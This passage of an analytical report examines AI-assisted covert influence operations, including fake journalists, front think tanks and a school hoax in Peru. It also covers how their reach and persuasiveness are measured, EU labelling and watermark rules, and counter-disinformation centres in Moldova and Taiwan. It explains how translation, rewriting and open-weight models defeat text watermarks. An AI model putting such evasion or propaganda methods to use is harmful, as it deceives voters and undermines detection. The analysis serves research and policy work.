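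Other trends involve deception, including fake identities, hidden locations and material that appears independent. In the Iranian case, operators working for state propaganda institutions attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as Brookings. In the Emirati case, an operator whom Anthropic links to government officials ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. One part of the report describes the testimony as delivered, while another describes its delivery as unconfirmed.

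The nine cases are useful descriptions of what operators do, but they are weak evidence that any of it is becoming more common. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Suppose a company stops 20 commercial operations in each of two years. If it publishes one of them in the first year and three in the second, readers may think the commercial trade has tripled.

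The finding that most operations reached few real people has a similar problem. Anthropic catches some operations before they find an audience, and it cannot measure the ones it misses. Operators who stay hidden longer may reach more people.

Martin notes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. It would help to know how many accounts the company closed for influence operations (especially by language and target country), how long each had been active, and what share of bans the company later reversed. These figures would still cover only the operators the company caught.

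A second list of operations, compiled separately by outside researchers, would make it possible to estimate how many a model company had missed. For example, the company might find 40 operations and the researchers 20 that used the same model, with five on both lists. The company would then have caught a quarter of the operations the researchers found. If it also caught a quarter of all the others, the total would be about 160. The real number would probably be higher, because the most conspicuous operations are likely to be on both lists. Tips between the company and the researchers would also distort the estimate, because the lists would no longer be independent.

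Companies have reasons not to publish more. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some news coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had uncovered the misuse. Martin quotes his prediction that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to. Agranovich may therefore sympathise with another AI company, but a disclosure requirement would presumably apply to Google too. Simply counting disclosed cases could also punish the companies that investigate most thoroughly, because a company that never looks for misuse has none to report.

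Malaysian authorities have had to rely on a foreign company's willingness to answer their questions. The youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association (a political party) and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation and stronger laws, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reported that the government asked Anthropic for information. The regulator planned to review the answer before deciding whether to take legal action, and Malaysia was also drafting a law on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026).

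On 23 November, more than ten weeks after the report came out, the deputy communications minister told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic and had made no further progress (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It may have reason for caution, because the operators had sought business from the regulator and promoted the country's head of government.

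## Whether the material reaches and persuades people

A model company can count the articles an operator requests, as Anthropic did with LKM's 8,913 articles, but the total does not show whether anyone read them. People who read a false story may not believe it, and those who believe it may vote as they would have anyway. Researchers therefore need different kinds of evidence for output, reach, persuasion and political effect.

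| Level | What it means | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Operators produced and published material | Records of requests to the model, or copies of the published text |
| Reach | Real people saw it | Audience figures that exclude bots, or coverage by independent outlets |
| Persuasion | Seeing it changed what people believed | A comparison with similar people who did not see it |
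| Political effect | It changed a vote, a policy or how officials behaved | Voting or policy records, and grounds for ruling out other causes |

The companies that catch operators have good evidence on what the operators produce and some on how many people it reaches. Researchers have mostly measured persuasion in experiments, usually with people who had not been targeted by a real operation. Political effects are much harder to measure because voters have many other reasons to change their minds.

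### Dark Clark and the Peruvian schools

On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI described two groups of users it had banned, one in Russia and one in Iran. It named the Russian operation Dark Clark and put it in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

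The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the resulting claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

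The operation also had a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. Someone using the invented name Mia Clark hired and paid researchers in the region and directed their work. OpenAI found that the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

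The high rating came from a different project. The operators claimed in internal reports that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about such events. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

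Outsiders can confirm the later steps of this story more easily than the earlier ones. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet, *Extra*, reported on one event at a school. OpenAI found the press coverage, and the politician reacted in public. The operators' own reports are the source for the claims that they sent the emails and that several schools complied.

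A politician's reaction is enough for a Category 5 rating, but it is evidence of reach rather than persuasion, because a far-right Polish politician probably disapproved of Bandera already. The rating also doesn't measure what the model contributed, since anyone with good Spanish could have written a convincing email to a school.

### Why operators' claims need checking

OpenAI warned that the Dark Clark operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their superiors presumably could not check every claim from Moscow.

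Some of the claims are hard to judge even with access to the reports. The operators took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, the organisation behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Lautman writes that OpenAI could not determine whether Politology also ran Dark Clark. The operators may have been reporting their own organisation's work if it did, but were probably taking credit for someone else's if it did not.

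A document that describes a plan before the event is better evidence than one that claims credit afterwards, when the operator could have learned everything from news reports. Other claims are too vague to check this way. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation of a Russian team that publishes fake stories under the names of real news outlets, quotes an apparent boast that "our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens". Even if many people in the West shared the team's views, they might have held them before it published anything.

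### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, relied on the model more directly. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one a month for each invented journalist. OpenAI thought the operators looked like a commercial firm working for a client but could not identify them.

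Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Editors who reject weak articles also save the operators some of the work of reviewing them.

Some placements are less impressive than others. One invented journalist posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff reviewing the post first. Middle East Monitor, based in the United Kingdom, is a better example of placement in an established outlet. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites, and has since taken down their author pages.

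The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The comparison is useful because the same people used the same company's models for both, but it is not a controlled experiment, since a comment is shorter than an article and easier to ignore.

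One of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but probably only a fraction of them read any particular article.

### The Burke Institute and the advantage of a real outlet

The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had a small audience despite its elaborate front. Its website claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among its experts. It also listed experts from the Council on Foreign Relations who had never agreed to appear, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

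OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, by researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The website also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. ChatGPT wrote none of this material. The operators used it mainly for posts promoting the site, and most of those posts got few views. Their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some mentioned the institute.

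Both Russian operations had a fake research body, so that alone cannot explain why OpenAI rated one in Category 5 and the other at the low end of Category 3. The Social Research Center may have had no more readers than the Burke Institute. Dark Clark apparently got its rating because real news outlets carried the Peruvian story to their own audiences.

Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase the volume of an operation's material and improve its translations, but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution. OpenAI now reports that distribution also mattered across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. An established outlet already has readers who trust it, and other journalists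 may repeat what it publishes.

Part of this pattern comes from how the scale is defined. An operation enters Category 4 by getting into mainstream media, whatever the size of its audience. A post from an account with half a million real followers could reach more people than an article in a small magazine and still get a lower rating. Comparing how many people read each item would be a fairer test, but outlets seldom publish those figures.

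Even so, volume seems to matter less than placement. Anthropic rated LKM's thousands of articles, published on sites the network had created itself, as Category 2, while OpenAI rated fewer than 100 articles by the invented journalists as Category 4. In a small country, an editor with few staff may especially welcome a well-written free article, and a single outlet may reach a large share of the public.

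### What the persuasion experiments measured

OpenAI's evidence on these operations lacks a comparison between people who read the material and similar people who did not. Experiments make this comparison by randomly assigning people to see the material or not. Josh Goldstein, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, tested written articles with Chao and other colleagues in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Two 2025 papers tested conversations with chatbots: *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues.

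| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein, Chao and colleagues | 8,221 Americans | Read a real propaganda article or one by GPT-3 on the same claim | Agreement rose from 24.4% to 47.4% with the real articles and 43.5% with GPT-3's |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 people in the United Kingdom | Discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models | Up to about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement |
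| Hause Lin and colleagues | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles | Talked to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates | About 4 points out of 100 among likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris model; about 10 among opposing voters in Canada and Poland |

Goldstein and Chao's team used six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Russia or Iran. The originals raised agreement with their main claims by 23.0 percentage points, and GPT-3's versions raised it by 19.1. GPT-3's articles could match the originals when a person improved the instructions or discarded weak articles. Participants answered immediately after reading, and few probably had firm views beforehand on some of the claims, such as whether most American drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. GPT-3 is also now a very old model. The later DCWeekly survey, which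 used articles from a real operation, also found little difference between copied and machine-written text.

In Hackenburg's experiments, additional training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% gain would raise a 10-point effect to about 15 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

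With extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so someone running an influence operation might not need a company's best model. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short message from the same model. However, most of the bots that DFRLab studied in the occupied parts of Ukraine ignored other commenters, so they did not gain this advantage.

The Polish experiment is the closest of these to a country under foreign pressure, because Russian operators target Poland and one of the Telegram channels linked to the Burke Institute campaign focused on it. Still, Polish has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of training text, so the result may not carry over to Sango. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

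A voter who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 on these scales still prefers the other candidate. A 10-point change could decide a vote only for someone who was already close to the middle, so it is not the same as a 10-point swing in an election.

### Paid readers and scrolling voters

The researchers paid people in these experiments to read an article or hold a conversation. A voter who comes across the same article on Facebook may glance at the headline and move on. Participants in the chatbot experiments also knew they were talking to an AI, which an operator would hide. It isn't obvious whether hiding it would make the model more or less persuasive.

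If a post appears on the screens of *R* people, a share *a* read it properly and reading it persuades a share *e* of them, the number of people it persuades is

*R* × *a* × *e*

Suppose a post appears on 200,000 people's screens and 5% of them read it. If reading it has the same effect as reading GPT-3's articles, 19% of those 10,000 readers, or 1,900 people, will newly agree with its main claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. If the same is true of the post, 760 people will still agree a month later. If one in 20 of them votes differently as a result, the post will have changed 38 votes.

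All these figures except the 19% and the two-fifths are invented, and small changes to them would greatly alter the result. The example still shows why a view count can't be used to estimate votes. It also assumes that the post's readers are as open to persuasion as the experiment's participants, but many people who choose to read an attack on a politician already dislike the politician.

Experiments could also underestimate how persuasive an operation can be. Participants usually see the material once, while a real operator may repeat the same accusation for months. The operator can also choose an audience likely to be receptive. People may find a story more believable when a friend or favourite influencer shares it than when it appears in a survey.

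### The case that the effects are small

One of the best studies of a real operation examined the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts during the 2016 American election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the posts in their Twitter feeds. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to people who were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

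People wrote the posts in that operation, which predated language models. Using a model would not necessarily have brought the posts a wider audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported no significant increase in the operators' audiences due to the company's services. In October 2026 the company wrote that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier.

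DiResta writes that questions remain about whether foreign influence campaigns affect public opinion. She sensibly separates production, persuasion and power in her essay's title, because evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the others. An operator who writes twice as many articles may not persuade anyone or gain any power if the same people read them and already agree.

This case is strongest for national elections, where people have many sources of information and often a settled preference. It is weaker for a vote as close as Moldova's 2024 referendum, and for subjects people know little about. An average across 1,500 Americans could also miss a large effect on a small group.

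### What surveys of voters can miss

In *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren examined whether Storm-1516 had changed what people talked about, rather than what they believed. Over about a year and a half, they followed 11 false stories that President Zelensky had made luxury purchases. They discussed the paper with Dean Jackson in an interview that Jackson and Hendrix published in December 2026.

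Each story introduced a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelensky, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's shopping. The researchers measured what share of the X posts mentioning him also contained that word. The share was close to zero in the weeks before a story appeared and averaged 8% in the week afterwards.

Linvill said that any marketing company would be proud of such a figure. He may be right, but the figure doesn't show whether people believed the Cartier story, because a post mocking it would contain the same words as a post by someone who believed it. A false story can also gain a larger share of posts without displacing other subjects. If people normally write 92,000 posts about Zelensky in a week and a false story adds 8,000, it accounts for 8% of the total even though nobody has stopped discussing the war. Storm-1516 also used paid influencers,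 so the figure cannot show how much a language model contributed.

Still, this is better evidence of influence than a view count, because the researchers compared the conversation before and after each story. Linvill argued that an operation can affect policymakers who mistake the conversation for public opinion. The Peruvian hoax similarly drew a response from a Polish politician, whether or not it persuaded many Polish voters. A propaganda story can therefore have a political effect even if few members of the public believe it.

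Repetition is another reason to be careful with results from single articles. Psychologists have long found that people tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, and a model makes it easy to repeat one accusation in many different wordings. However, the few Americans who saw most of the Internet Research Agency's posts were exposed repeatedly, and Eady and colleagues still found no clear sign of a change.

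The evidence about trust is thinner. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), a brief from an American security research organisation, argues that generative AI is creating "a crisis of authenticity and trust". People might stop believing real news because they know how easily a model can imitate it, and an experiment that tests belief in one article would not detect this. But trust in news and governments also falls because of corruption, war and high prices. To separate these causes, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and know which of them had encountered the propaganda. They would also need to account for publicity about the propaganda, because a reader who has never seen an article by an invented journalist may trust real journalists less after learning that seven invented ones got into print.

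## Labelling rules, national centres and advance warnings

Governments, companies and volunteers have tried marking or labelling machine-written text, exposing propaganda campaigns through national centres and warning people in advance. Marks and labels would have made little difference to most of the operations documented so far. Centres and warnings look more useful but are hard to evaluate. Public responses to propaganda can also do harm, because readers who learn about fake journalists may start to distrust real ones.

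### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally.

| Who | Duty for text | Main exception | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, such as OpenAI | Put a mark in the text that software can read, and offer a way to detect it | Standard editing and minor changes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
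| Deployer, such as a news site | Tell readers that AI generated or altered a text published to inform them about a matter of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, set the December date but did not give deployers the same extension. Violators face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

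The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the editorial exception narrowly. The reviewer has to know the subject and check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The publisher should also disclose who is responsible and how to contact them. If AI substantially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

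Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in June 2026. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires a watermark only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* puts that at about 150 words and notes that the threshold may fall as the technology improves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and prove in some other way that they do.

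### A watermark made of word choices

A picture file can carry hidden data about its origin, but plain text can carry such data only in its words. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It randomly divides the model's vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then makes the model more likely to choose the favoured ones. In the original version, the division changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the secret key can count the favoured tokens.

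If the favoured tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of *T* tokens by a human writer should contain about γ*T* of them by chance. The checker calculates

*z* = (count − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies by chance. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured, and the checker finds 90 favoured tokens. Chance alone would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The score is therefore 40/6.1, or about 6.5.

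If the count followed a bell curve, as checkers often assume, a human text would score 6.5 or higher about once in 30 billion times. An exact calculation that treats each token as an independent draw gives about once in 1.5 billion. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that *z*-scores produce more false alarms than expected. The difference hardly matters at 6.5, but it could for a text close to the threshold.

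The next table applies the formula to other texts. In each watermarked text, 45% of the tokens that still carry the signal are favoured.

| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked article | 200 | 90 | 6.5 |
| The same article after rewriting removes the signal from half the tokens | 200 | 70 | 3.3 |
| The same article translated | 200 | About 50 | About 0 |
| Watermarked comment | 20 | 9 | 2.1 |

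A checker that flags scores above 4 will catch only the first of these. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the comment too, but it would also flag about 4% of human comments of that length, because they would contain at least nine favoured tokens by chance.

Translation removes the watermark because the translator chooses new words, and rewriting weakens it for a similar reason. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that changing one token can also affect the scores of the tokens after it, because the checker uses the preceding words to determine which tokens were favoured.

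An operator using an open-weight model can leave out the watermark, because the software that runs the model adds it as the text is generated. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the code suggested building marks into the weights of such models during training. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, urged the drafters to keep that measure, but the final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. The AI Act covers open-source systems, but the European Commission says that a company releasing only a model has no duty to mark text under Article 50. An operator who builds a writing system around that model could count as the system's provider, and would then be legally responsible for marking the text it produces.

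Ordinary readers may not be able to check for a watermark. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. Fact-checkers get free access, and from February 2027 they should no longer have to try each company's detector in turn.

### The rules applied to real operations

Most of the operations in the earlier sections published their material before August 2026, so the new rules did not apply to them. If the rules had been in force, they would have covered many of the websites. LKM would have had to label its articles because it is a French company. The rules also apply to a deployer outside the EU if it foresees that people in the EU will see its material, which would include whoever runs CopyCop's French sites.

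These operators invented newsrooms to hide who they were, so they would have been unlikely to disclose that a model wrote the articles. The authorities would have to identify an operator before they could fine it, and would then have trouble collecting the fine in Moscow. Watermarks might have helped with LKM, which used Claude to write long articles, but probably not with CopyCop, because its operators appear to run their own models.

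The Pravda network would escape the marking rule for a different reason. The European Commission's guidelines list AI translation among the minor changes that need no hidden mark, because translation is not supposed to alter the meaning. But they also give a translation reviewed by a person as an example of text that needs no visible label, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a political subject does need one. By that reading, the network would have to label millions of pages.

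Comments are too short for the code's watermark, and the visible label does not apply to messages in a small, closed chat group. A separate part of Article 50 requires that AI systems disclose that they are AI when they talk directly to people, including as bots on social networks. The Telegram bots in Moldova would plainly have broken that rule if Moldova had been in the EU and a model had written their comments, but disclosure would have made the bots useless to the people who ran them.

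Sputnik's former editor might even have qualified for the editorial exception when the material was a genuine opinion poll, because someone who knew the subject could have checked the figures and Sputnik could have taken responsibility for the article. The label covers only how a text was made, so readers would not learn from it that a true story had been chosen to mislead them.

Labels could also make unlabelled text look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without them. AI labels don't warn that a text is false, so the effect may be weaker. Still, if honest newsrooms label their machine-written articles and propagandists don't, readers could trust the propaganda more because it has no label.

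### What Moldova's centre does

Moldova's parliament created the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation in 2023. Before the 2025 election, the Centre's analysts uncovered CopyCop's Romanian-language sites by tracing a network from one suspicious Telegram channel and comparing it with known operations. The Centre also archives such cases, publishes reports, and advises officials and foreign partners.

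Its public assessment of the campaign appeared on 3 October 2025, ten days after analysts noticed the first sites and five days after the vote. It may have warned officials or platforms sooner. Voters need this information before they vote, though a report published after an election can still help the next country that the same operators target.

The Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation's *Informational Threats Facing the Republic of Moldova*, its annual report for 2025, sorts the channels of Russian influence into six groups:

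- official statements, such as Russian claims that the West controls Moldova
- state media, which turn those claims into news
- local proxies, including supposed experts and cultural events
- amplification on social networks, such as posts about people freezing during the energy crisis
- foreign sites that appear to confirm a story independently
- infrastructure, such as apps that deliver material directly to people's phones

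This system helps analysts trace how a story moves between channels. In January 2025, for example, the Russian embassy blamed the Moldovan government for gas shortages in Transnistria. The Centre treats such official statements as the source of themes that other channels then adapt. It found that officials made statements only at selected moments, while proxies and social media accounts were active for most of the year. Closing one channel would therefore probably not stop a story for long.

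But some of what the Centre records is not deceptive. An ambassador who visits a library in a Russian-speaking town is doing public diplomacy, even if the visit is unwelcome. The Centre also says Russia aims to portray the government as corrupt and incompetent and to blame closer ties with the EU for economic problems. Moldova's opposition can sincerely make the same arguments, so making them is not evidence of an operation in the way that shared servers and hidden payments are.

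This distinction could become more important because the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation expects Russian messages in 2026 to sound more moderate and to appeal to "pragmatism, balance, peace". Those messages will be harder to tell from the speeches of a politician who actually wants these things.

According to the report, the Centre has moved from describing incidents to anticipating them. That would be an improvement, but the Centre is judging its own work. It could test the claim better by publishing dated forecasts, counting how many came true, and measuring the time between each detection and the first public warning.

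### Taiwan and the European Democracy Shield

Taiwan divides the work among more bodies. The National Security Bureau counts suspicious accounts and reports to lawmakers, while police investigate election disinformation and refer suspects to prosecutors. Independent groups such as the Taiwan FactCheck Center check individual claims. This makes it harder for one agency to decide alone what counts as foreign propaganda, but the resulting figures can be difficult to compare.

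Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since January 2020, makes it a crime to carry out certain political activities, such as campaigning or lobbying, when a hostile foreign power directs or funds them. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The Kuomintang objected that the law was vague and could be used against people with ordinary links to China. However, prosecutors must prove in court that the accused had a connection to the foreign sponsor, and agreeing with Beijing would not be enough to prove this.

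The European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a set of EU-wide measures, in November 2025. Its main new body is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, meant to help national authorities share warnings and expertise. Member states can choose whether to take part in the centre, and the Commission intended to involve candidate countries such as Moldova. The plan also includes a European network of fact-checkers and a protocol for responding to serious information incidents under the EU's rules for online platforms.

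Sharing evidence should help, because the same operators keep reappearing. French investigators had already exposed CopyCop sites, and Moldovan officials could use that knowledge when similar sites appeared in Romanian. But the centre would depend on national authorities to find the sites, and a country could ignore a neighbour's warning if it considered the warning exaggerated.

### Georgia and the label of foreign agent

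Any government with the power to expose foreign influence may be tempted to use it against domestic critics. In Georgia, for example, parliament passed a law in 2024 requiring organisations that received more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The ruling party, Georgian Dream, said it wanted transparency. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, strongly recommended repealing the law. In 2025 Georgia added a foreign agents law with prison sentences of up to five years.

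The 2024 law would have been a poor way to find any of the operations described so far, because Politology, REST and Storm-1516 hid their sponsors and would have had no reason to register honestly. The law most affected Georgian election monitors and fact-checkers, because they relied heavily on Western grants and usually disclosed them. Some of these groups had been investigating Russian disinformation.

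Moldova's Centre, by contrast, studies campaigns, does not require critics to register, and has published technical evidence that outsiders can check. However, its first director, Ana Revenco, had been interior minister in a PAS government, which gives the opposition some reason to doubt its independence. Moldova's electoral commission also excluded two pro-Russian parties shortly before the 2025 vote over alleged illegal financing. The Centre did not make that decision, but voters who supported those parties may not distinguish between the two bodies.

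A fair rule would have to apply to covert conduct whichever party benefits, and let the accused challenge the evidence. By that standard, a report about servers registered under false names is much safer than a public list of organisations with foreign donors. The Centre could also strengthen its case by exposing any covert operation it finds that favours the government.

### Teaching people before they meet the claim

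The longest follow-up in the region comes from Ukraine, where IREX, an American nonprofit, ran workshops called Learn to Discern that taught people to recognise manipulation and check sources. *Winning the War on State-Sponsored Propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) compared participants with similar people who had not attended. A year and a half after the workshops, participants were 13% more likely to identify and analyse a fake news story correctly, and 25% more likely to say they checked several news sources.

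Those are relative increases, so 13% might mean a rise from 50% of people to 56.5%. The researchers did not assign people to the workshops at random, and people who sign up for a media course may already be more careful readers. IREX was also evaluating its own programme. Even so, an effect still visible after 18 months is unusual in this field.

Advertisements reach many more people than workshops. In autumn 2022 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, showed short videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia about how propagandists scapegoat Ukrainian refugees and spread fear of them. The videos got 38 million views. Jigsaw reported that the share of viewers who could identify the techniques rose by as much as 8 percentage points. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the videos worked best in Poland and had little or no discernible effect in Slovakia. This may be because Jigsaw had dubbed them into Slovak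 instead of making them for a Slovak audience.

In other small countries too, a cheaply translated advance-warning campaign may fail, just as cheap propaganda does. Recognising a technique in a survey is easier than noticing it in a relative's post. Jigsaw's figures do not show whether viewers changed what they believed about refugees.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer idea of how long such videos work, based on five experiments elsewhere with 11,759 people. Written and video lessons could remain effective for a month, while the effect of a game faded faster, and reminders helped the effects last. Russian operators began attacking Moldovan leaders months before the vote, so the effect of a single round of videos would probably have worn off before the final weeks,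 when claims of fraud became common.

### Fact-checking private messages in Taiwan

Prebunking cannot cover a story that nobody foresaw, so people still have to check claims after they appear. This is often difficult in Taiwan because people share rumours in private chats on the messaging app LINE, where fact-checkers cannot see them. Cofacts, a volunteer project, asks people to forward doubtful messages to a chatbot. If the project's database contains a similar message, the chatbot returns volunteers' answers. If it doesn't, the message joins a public queue, and a language model can provide a preliminary analysis in the meantime.

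Zhao and Naaman (2023) compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese fact-checking services and found that its volunteers usually answered faster and with similar accuracy. Speed matters because a reader who waits two days may already have forwarded the rumour. Cofacts also works in the language and the app that people already use, which a foreign fact-checking site cannot offer.

An operator could strain this system by having a language model reword one rumour many times, so Cofacts would need to match messages by meaning. The project's own model may also be unreliable when a story is new and local, because data voids affect it as they do any other chatbot.

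Mistakes in automatic answers can mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly labelled most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve people's overall ability to tell true from false. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain verdict. Newer models make fewer such errors, but the result is a good reason to keep Cofacts' volunteers.

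### When warnings make people doubt everything

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. It reports that all three made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones.

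Even a small loss of trust matters because most news is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person sees 900 true stories and 100 false ones. A warning lowers the share of false stories they believe from 40% to 30%, and the share of true ones from 70% to 65%. They now believe 10 fewer false stories and 45 fewer true ones.

| | True stories rejected | False stories believed | Total mistakes |
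|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| After the warning | 315 | 30 | 345 |

The gap between the two percentages has grown from 30 points to 35, so the person is now better at telling true stories from false ones, but they make more mistakes overall. However, believing one forged story about a candidate on election day could do more harm than doubting several ordinary news reports. The change is also more likely to help somebody who gets most of their news from channels full of propaganda.

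This is a particular problem in Moldova, where the Centre believes Russia wants people to lose trust in elections and public institutions. A general warning that foreign lies are everywhere could help Russia achieve this. A warning that a specific video with a BBC logo is a forgery gives viewers less reason to doubt the real BBC, but someone has to find the video before viewers see it.
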